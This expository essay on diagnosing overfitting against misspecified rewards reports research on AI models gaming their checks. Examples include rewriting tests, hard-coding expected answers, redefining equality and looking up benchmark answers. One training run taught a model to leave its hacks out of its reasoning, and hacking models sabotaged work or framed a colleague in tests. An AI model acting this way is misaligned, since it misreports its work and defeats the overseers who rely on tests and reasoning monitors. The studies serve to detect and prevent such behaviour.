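Bai and colleagues did find a better way to use a fixed number of comparisons. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models, and another on the same number drawn equally from early, improved and recently trained models. The raters clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the second reward model. Newer answers are closer to those that optimisation will produce, so labelling them reduces the shift gap. Gao and colleagues' curve predicts a similar benefit. If a team covers the distance *d* in *k*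 equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each round, the gold score should rise by an extra β*d* log *k*, provided that α and β stay the same. But the raters both supplied the training data and judged the final chatbots, so their preference doesn't show that the chatbot improved in ways they tend to overlook.

### The arithmetic of ensembles

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that they make separately. If *k* models have errors of equal variance and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average keeps this fraction of one model's error variance:

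ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*

Averaging five models with independent errors leaves 1/5, or 20%, of a single model's error variance. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.8, averaging leaves 0.8 + 0.2/5, or 84%. The typical size of the error then falls by only about 8%, because it depends on the square root of the variance.

| Number of models | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
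|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 84% |
| 20 | 5% | 52.5% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 80% |

A correlation of 0.8 means the models share 80% of their error variance, which adding more models cannot remove. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for the trained language model. As more reward models are averaged, its performance approaches what it would be under the average score of infinitely many, which still includes any bias they share.

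Some ensembles score answers more cautiously than a plain average does. They use the lowest of the models' scores, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average, so an answer scores lower when the models disagree. Suppose five reward models score three answers. The last column shows the average minus half the variance.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
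|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor, fools one model | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Poor, fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging the reward models' scores ranks the answer that one model overrates above the good answer. Both cautious rules correct this by penalising disagreement between the models. All three rules still put the answer that every model overrates in first place, because the models don't disagree about it.

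### Ensembles in practice

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a gold model and ensembles of five reward models. They also ran the test with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation, but plain averaging did not when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

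In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced final performance. An ensemble can therefore let developers optimise further with a smaller penalty.

These are good results for faults that come from learning, but the wrong labels in the experiment were random. Random mistakes favour no particular kind of answer, so a reward model trained on enough labels can still learn roughly the right preference. If a quarter of the labels had been wrong because raters always chose the longer answer, all five models could have learned to reward length.

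In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons and found more mixed results. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained each network on the comparisons five times. At the largest size, all 25 reward models for summaries were about 71% accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed 60% of the time. Models that shared their pretraining disagreed about 43% of the time, which suggests that their errors were more alike.

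When a single reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90.0% for one whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons judged the summaries, so all three figures may be too high. Pretraining five networks from scratch takes much more compute than repeating only the final stage of training.

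Even the more varied ensembles left some exploits intact. In a dataset of helpful conversations, about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were formatted as lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half the chatbot's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy made another set of summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong.

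The lists and the long summaries may need different fixes. Lists were equally common among the answers that raters preferred and those they rejected, so there is no sign that raters favoured them. The reward models all seem to have made the same mistake in extrapolating from the same data, and comparisons between lists and ordinary paragraphs could correct it. Raters did slightly prefer longer summaries, and optimisation exaggerated that preference. More comparisons might teach the models where extra length stops pleasing raters, but the summaries would still be too long if readers want shorter ones than the raters do.

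Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that using different seeds, or even different models, doesn't guarantee that the models' errors will differ once optimisation starts to select for them. The number of models in an ensemble is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives. A team would need to measure how the models' errors correlate on optimised answers, which again requires some answers with trustworthy labels.

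### Answers that a program can check

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models comes from a different kind of reward, in which a program checks each answer. A perfect checker would remove the problem of biased raters, but many checkers accept some wrong answers, and training can exploit these errors just as it exploits errors in a reward model.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an unusually direct test. The researchers wrote an exact checker and seven faulty versions of it, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the faulty ones. The exact checker scored every answer during training, so they didn't have to infer the damage from a later benchmark. In every repeated run, training on one overly generous checker produced a lower true reward than training on the exact checker. Another faulty checker caused still more exploitation.

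The harm a faulty checker does can depend on how the model behaves before training. In one set of experiments in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when half of the relevant answers exploited the checker at the start, the acceptance rate rose throughout training while correctness fell. When the initial share was 10%, both rose. The paper also gives cases in which correctness changes differently during training but the checker's record is the same, so a team that looked only at the checker's output could not tell them apart.

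When no program can check an answer, developers sometimes have a language model grade it against a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak grader with a strong one. The weak grader agreed with a panel of reference graders on 76% to 82% of judgements, and the strong one agreed on 92%. Some of the increase in reward during training comes from better answers and some from exploiting the grader's mistakes. The researchers count a grader's judgement as a mistake only when the whole panel rejects it, so their estimates leave out any error that a panel member shares.

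The most encouraging recent result comes from adding a little reliable information about the goal. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer that was right only 30% of the time. Training on a learned proxy alone raised the proxy's value to 0.959, but true accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%. By the end, the model copied the suggestion almost every time.

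Checking 5% of the answers and substituting the true results for the proxy's scores left accuracy at 32%. Checking 20% raised it to only 45%, because the proxy still supplied most of the reward. But when the researchers used the checked answers to correct the proxy, 1,288 checks were enough to reach 98% accuracy, the same as checking all 25,600 answers. These counts exclude 4,096 labels they used to set up the reward model. Arithmetic is an easy case, since a program can check each answer instantly and with certainty. A help desk would have to ask a customer, for each check, whether the problem had gone away.

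## How to tell the causes apart, including cases that are neither

Some unintended solutions come from neither a small sample nor a wrong measure. The best-known example involves CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A program generates the levels, so researchers can create as many as they want. With enough levels and training, agents learned to play almost perfectly on all of them.

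In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the far right and the only reward was 10 points for collecting it. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal.

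In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels and rewarded it for collecting coins, which is what the designers wanted. Neither the reward nor a shortage of levels was the problem. The agent collected a randomly placed coin in about 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5%, since an agent can easily hit the coin in passing. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

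### Why more levels don't help

In an ordinary CoinRun level, the coin is at the end, so "collect the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same 10 points. Their totals stay equal however many of these levels the agent trains on, so the reward doesn't favor either one. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier for its network, and running to the end seems to be easier.

Rewriting the reward wouldn't help either. If an engineer added a penalty of 100 points for running past a coin, training would go on exactly as before, because no agent can run past a coin that lies against the end wall and so none would ever incur the penalty.

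Moving the coin in some training levels means that an agent that seeks it earns more than one that ignores it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and that more randomisation helped further. In a set of 100,000 levels, that is 2,000 levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55% of those, it misses about 900 coins and loses 0.9% of the possible reward. No other level rewards it for ignoring the coin, so even this small loss favours the right goal.

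The amount of variation needed differs between games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. Spreading the cheese over a small region near the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

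An engineer who calls the CoinRun failure overfitting and asks for more data is therefore right or wrong depending on which data they add. Another 100,000 levels from the same generator would change nothing, while 2,000 levels with the coin somewhere else could largely fix the problem.

### Shortcuts, ambiguity and tanks

Similar failures occur in systems that classify pictures or text. In *shortcut learning*, a system relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the grass in photographs of cows. This can happen because of *underspecification*, where several solutions fit the training data equally well, so the data don't single out the one the designers want.

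Another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows this ambiguity. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things. Only the designers can say, because the training levels are identical in both cases.

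The most famous example of a shortcut is probably fictional. In the usual story, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classifies held-out photographs perfectly, then does no better than chance on new ones. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

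Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions of the story, the oldest from the early 1990s, but could not find a primary source. They differ on which army owned the tanks, which pictures were sunny, and whether the network had detected clouds, shadows or a difference in film development. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The published paper mentions no such failure, and an earlier report from the project describes processing that removed differences in overall brightness. Gwern concludes that the story never happened as told and probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference.

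The versions also differ on whether the network first passes a test on held-out photographs from the original collection, which is the detail that matters most for a diagnosis. In some it does, which counts against overfitting in the narrow sense. In others it fails on the first new photographs, so a listener could reasonably suspect overfitting. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who told the story in 1992, suggested that one could equally say the network had been using "a different definition" all along, which amounts to underspecification.

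Researchers deliberately trained a classifier badly, so that it told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people would notice the fault when shown what the classifier had relied on. Almost all of them did, as Gwern notes. Showing people what a classifier relied on can therefore help them find a shortcut, although this one was easy to recognise.

### Four measurements

A team can separate most of these causes with four measurements:

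1. the proxy score on the training data
2. the proxy score on fresh data of the same kind
3. the proxy score under changed conditions
4. an independent judgement of whether the outputs achieve their purpose

The first three show the sampling gap and any loss under new conditions, and the fourth shows the proxy gap. The table assumes the system scores well on its training data. If it doesn't, the model may be too simple or training may have gone badly, and the team should check for those problems first.

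| Fresh data, same kind | Changed conditions | Independent judgement | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | Bad | Overfitting | More examples of the same kind, or regularisation |
| Good | Bad, and the system flounders | Good in the old conditions | Distribution shift | Train on examples from the new conditions |
| Good | Bad, but the system acts competently | Good in the old conditions | Goal misgeneralisation | Vary the training conditions so that the wrong goal earns less |
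| Good | Good | Bad | Misspecification | Change the labels, reward or tests |

The second measurement works only if the fresh data are independent of the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, such as test examples that nearly duplicated training examples. Judges classified 57% of the final solutions as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Asking for valid methods in the prompt lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. If an agent builds a model by exploiting such shortcuts, a good score on supposedly fresh data may provide no evidence against overfitting.

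The third measurement requires guessing which conditions matter. New scenery in CoinRun would not have exposed the wrong goal, because the coin would still have been at the end of the level.

The judge should also look at outputs in the changed conditions, because a faulty reward can work well in training and fail only elsewhere, as some of the rewards people wrote for the food-and-water game did. This kind of failure resembles goal misgeneralisation, but Langosco and colleagues point out that the unwanted behaviour scores highly under a faulty reward, as it did in the boat race, and poorly in goal misgeneralisation.

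It may take another experiment to tell whether a system is acting incompetently or pursuing the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents had one component that chose actions and another that predicted future reward. The second predicted high rewards near the end wall whether or not there was a coin, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which fits a goal of going right better than a goal of going to the wall.

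Langosco and colleagues also formalised the distinction. They compared how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular square with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent going to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that had memorised its moves and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so most teams would have to rely on watching the system.

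### An invented fruit sorter

Suppose a company wants a camera to reject apples that are bruised inside. It trains a sorter on photographs that inspectors have labelled "bruised" or "sound". It also cuts some apples open to check for bruises independently of the inspectors. The table gives the percentage error rates of four possible sorters.

| Sorter | Training photographs | New photographs, same shed | New photographs, second shed | Same shed, judged by cutting apples open |
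|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 19 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 11 | 21 |

Sorter A has overfitted and needs more photographs. Sorter B fails in the second shed, perhaps because the lighting is different, and needs photographs from there. Langosco and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a classifier like B is sorting incompetently or sorting competently by the wrong feature. The answer would hardly affect the repair here. Sorter C agrees with the inspectors almost everywhere, but the inspectors can't see inside the apples, so it needs different labels.

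Sorter D has two faults. Its 21% error consists of 2 points of training error, a sampling gap of 8 points and a proxy gap of 11. If collecting four times as many photographs halves the sampling gap, the error falls to 17%. An engineer who had blamed overfitting might take this clear improvement as proof of the diagnosis, although most of the error would remain.

If the company instead cuts open the same number of apples and trains on what it finds, the proxy gap disappears and the error falls to about 10%. Doing both would bring it to about 6%. These figures assume that internal bruises are as easy to learn from a photograph as the inspectors' opinions. If the bruises don't show on the skin, new labels will mostly replace the proxy gap with training error, and the company will need a better sensor.

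Finding the second fault takes much less work than fixing it. Cutting open 200 apples would be enough to estimate the 21% figure to within about 6 points. The proxy gap could then be anywhere from about 5 to 17 points, but it would almost certainly be real.

### Does the objective prefer the better answer?

A team can sometimes learn a lot from a single failure. Ng describes an *optimisation verification test* for systems that score possible answers and search for the highest-scoring one. In one of his examples, someone says "I love machine learning" and a speech recogniser writes "I love robots". The test compares the scores of the two sentences.

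If the correct sentence has the higher score, the search failed to find it, so the team should improve the search. If the wrong sentence scores at least as high, the scoring function is at fault, and a better search would not help. Ng suggests repeating this comparison for each error in the dev set. If 95% of the errors come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors.

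The better answer doesn't have to be the best one. Ng's other example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands less smoothly than a human pilot. If the reward function scores the pilot's landing higher, the learning algorithm needs work, and otherwise the reward function does.

The boat race fails this test because finishing the course earns fewer points than circling the lagoon, while CoinRun passes because collecting the coin earns 10 points and missing it earns none. Comparing the agent's score with that of one good run can thus distinguish a misspecified reward from goal misgeneralisation. The test doesn't show how to fix the learning, however, and an engineer might respond to the CoinRun result by training the agent for longer on the same levels, even though it already scores almost perfectly on them.

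A bad result also needs careful diagnosis when the scoring function is itself a trained model. In the speech example, the scores are estimated probabilities, which may be wrong because the model was trained on too little speech. That would be overfitting inside the objective. Reward models for chatbots can have the same problem. If a reward model scores a bad answer above a good one, the team can show both answers to its raters. If most of them prefer the good answer, the reward model has learned their preferences badly, and more comparisons should help. If most prefer the bad answer too, training on more of their judgements would reinforce the error.

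### Tests that correct code must fail

When a coding agent passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, it may have exploited the tests or just written weak code. *ImpossibleBench* removes this ambiguity by making the visible tests contradict the task. It takes problems from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changes their tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so a test might require a prime-checking function to return false for 7. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different answer for the same input.

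The prompt told the models to follow the written description and, if a test contradicted it, to stop and report the problem. A solution that follows the description fails the altered tests, so nearly every pass violates the instructions. For the SWE-bench problems, the researchers ran the altered tests on both the original program and the developers' own fix, and kept only the problems where both failed.

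On the one-off SWE-bench problems, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which involve a single function instead of a large project, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that checked for the test input and returned the expected answer, counted calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time, or redefined "equals" so that any comparison succeeded.

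These violations can't be overfitting in the narrow sense, because more training on honest examples wouldn't make correct code pass. The models' dispositions don't explain all of them either. The standard set-up kept returning failed submissions to the model for another attempt. When the researchers added an option to flag the problem and end the task, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but made the models worse at the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped models from editing them, but not from cheating in the other ways.

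Newer models still vary widely in how often they cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test of this kind and forbade them to cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, Luna cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The extra sentence gave Luna a second objective that conflicted with the rule, so its higher rate partly reflects a poorly specified prompt.

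You also can't tell from a high cheating rate what went wrong in training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that a faulty reward is one possible cause. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that it could hack for reward. Its cheating rate on the LiveCodeBench part of *ImpossibleBench*, which it had not seen in training, rose from 3% to 38%, while its rate on the SWE-bench part rose only slightly.

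### When there is no independent judgement

All these tests depend on someone knowing what a good output looks like. Without the last column of the fruit table, Sorter C looks excellent and Sorter D looks much like Sorter A. The company would leave C unchanged and buy more photographs for D. More measurements of the proxy would not correct either decision, because they would not supply the missing information about the apples.

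The problem is harder in software, where often nobody knows the correct output (the oracle problem). A language model can act as the judge, but it may miss the same things as the tests. When *ImpossibleBench* asked Claude models to look for cheating in records of known violations, they caught 86% to 89% on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench problems. In one case they missed, the task was to stop a program from using an outdated setting, but the altered test required it. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the setting, citing "backward compatibility". The researchers could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

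Judgements of this kind can change a result greatly. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model can complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

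In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter argues that researchers should instead measure effects on real users, for example by testing whether a coding tool makes developers more productive. Such experiments would provide the missing judgement directly, but Reiter says they are very rare.

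## What wrong diagnoses have cost

A wrong objective can do a lot of damage even if no one mistakes it for overfitting. The damage can be attributed to a wrong diagnosis only if a team acted on that diagnosis. For the best-documented failures, there is good evidence of the damage but much less evidence of what the team believed before it found the cause.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how this happened.

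OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

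Changes that look harmless individually can combine in this way. In a hypothetical case, the original reward scores a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and three changes reduce that lead by 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The frank answer still scores higher after any one of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.05.

The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged flattery, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose the good scores over the testers' vague doubts and launched the update.

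A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. If people tend to like flattery in the short term, a trial with a million users would only have measured that preference more precisely. OpenAI later said that its A/B tests lacked the right signals and that its offline tests weren't broad or deep enough.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

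Nothing in either of OpenAI's accounts suggests that it first misdiagnosed the problem as overfitting. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which is a fault in the objective. The company made its mistake before the launch, when it trusted the proxy over people who had noticed a problem.

The update harmed users. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a conversation, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. This shows that the model could be dangerous, but the postmortem gives no estimate of how many real users the update harmed.

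### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They rely on commercial algorithms to find these patients, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared one widely used algorithm's scores with patients' later costs and health at a large academic hospital.

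The hospital wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but the algorithm predicted whose care would cost the most. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the difference in cost, such as poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

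Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for consideration. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold, but 46.5% in a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score. The hospital's data covered about 100,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient observed for one year), so with the gap removed, Black patients would have qualified automatically about 860 more times.

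The algorithm passed the test its makers had set, predicting costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Testing on held-out data with the same labels would not have exposed the problem.

An engineer might still have suspected that an algorithm trained on national data didn't suit this hospital, and retrained it on local patients. Obermeyer and colleagues did this as an experiment. They trained a model on two thirds of the hospital's data to predict costs and tested it on the rest, then did the same with two other labels. The table describes the patients each model ranked in its top 3%.

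| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Retraining on local costs did not reduce the bias. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group, compared with 17.7% under the original algorithm, although the second figure comes from the full sample. Retraining on the number of chronic conditions instead nearly doubled their share. That number is also a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

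The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million patients, roughly 75 times as many as the hospital study. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index of health and cost but kept the data, inputs and training process the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

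Doctors corrected very little of the bias. They decided which of the flagged patients to enrol, and 19.2% of those they enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

This case doesn't include a known misdiagnosis either. The manufacturer predicted costs, like the rest of the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost label would also have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

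A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), suggests that such a fault can be found with little data. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. It reports that its method could identify the least biased label from this sample. The method requires someone to suspect the label and have others to compare it with, and the cost records alone would not have met those requirements.

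### A penalty that made cheating harder to see

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

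According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who watched only the reasoning would have thought that cheating was falling.

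In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. But the run was small, and the signs of hacking are only an indirect measure of how often the model cheated.

Google correctly traced the problem to the penalty and uses the case to explain why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so no users were affected. The false impression that cheating had fallen still matters, because a team could easily have taken it as proof that a fix had worked.

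Regularisation may have a similar side effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. They tried three settings of the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, including no penalty. All four models learned to cheat under most settings. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest penalty was associated with more cases in which the written reasoning didn't match the cheating. An engineer who blamed overfitting and increased the penalty might therefore get a model that still cheated but was harder to catch.

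### Cheating on agent tests

False confidence is also a problem for people who use published scores to choose a model or judge its risks. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST described several ways AI agents cheat on tests of their abilities. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt contained no rule against it and the model had no reason to know better. This definition makes sense for measurement, since the score is misleading either way.

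But the examples need different repairs. METR found models changing the tests or the scoring code, so an evaluator would need to protect those files. The evaluation company Scale AI found models looking up the answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, agents searched a project's version history and found information about its future code. An evaluator could remove that information. Adding more tasks with the same loopholes would not have fixed any of these tests.

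Adding tasks can make the wrong conclusion look more secure. Suppose Model A honestly solves 60% of tasks. Model B honestly solves 50% and cheats on another 15%, so it scores 65%. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 points, so a careful buyer would not trust B's 5-point lead. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and the buyer would be almost certain that B was better, even though it honestly solves fewer tasks.

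NIST points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that stick more closely to the intended task. Those harmed include the developers of these models and customers who rely on the ranking. Scale AI's 15% figure measures how much access to one website raised scores. It doesn't show how many people chose the wrong model as a result, or what evaluators thought the scores meant before they discovered the cheating.

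### Does rewarded cheating spread?

A team that mistakes cheating for overfitting may keep training with the same faulty reward. At the least, this can waste computing time. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models stopped improving on the true reward at about the time they began to cheat, and two others got worse. Further training then raised the proxy score without raising the true reward.

The habit of cheating can also carry over to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* found that its models still cheated on harder programming problems, though less often than on easier ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. After training on some of the loopholes, GPT-OSS models exploited unfamiliar ones more often whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking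 generalises* (2025) trained models on examples of cheating that did little harm, and found that they then cheated much more often on tasks where cheating would do serious harm.

It is less certain whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models trained to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this with open models, and got consistent cheating but inconsistent misbehaviour elsewhere. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague to increase its influence. Another test was about disrupting a monitoring system. Most models that learned to cheat misbehaved more on these tests than models trained with the loopholes closed, but the size of the effect varied widely. The trading assistant framed its colleague in 65% of trials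 after one training run and in 15% after another, and the largest model, GPT-OSS 120b, showed little increase on either test.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found even less. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in varied coding environments that rewarded cheating. Both models cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks but showed almost no new misbehaviour on six tests Anthropic had used. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition to misbehave. They also say their training may have been too weak or too focused on programming to produce a broader effect.

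The published results may exaggerate the risk. A commenter on the post said that several earlier attempts to produce wider misbehaviour this way had failed and so were never published.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and several loopholes. Models that learned to cheat scored higher on a combined measure of misbehaviour, a broad effect that did not appear in models trained with the loopholes closed. The study also tested a repair that appeared more effective than it was.

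Earlier work had found that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable could stop it from becoming misaligned in other ways. The proposed explanation is that the model then has no reason to associate cheating with being bad. This also worked for Jose and Stastny. They then tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults.

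The model appeared to accept the idea. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates, and approved more of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misbehaviour measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those that hadn't. All four scores in the first group were higher than all five in the second, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. A team that relied on the model's stated opinions would have thought the repair was working when it was increasing misbehaviour.

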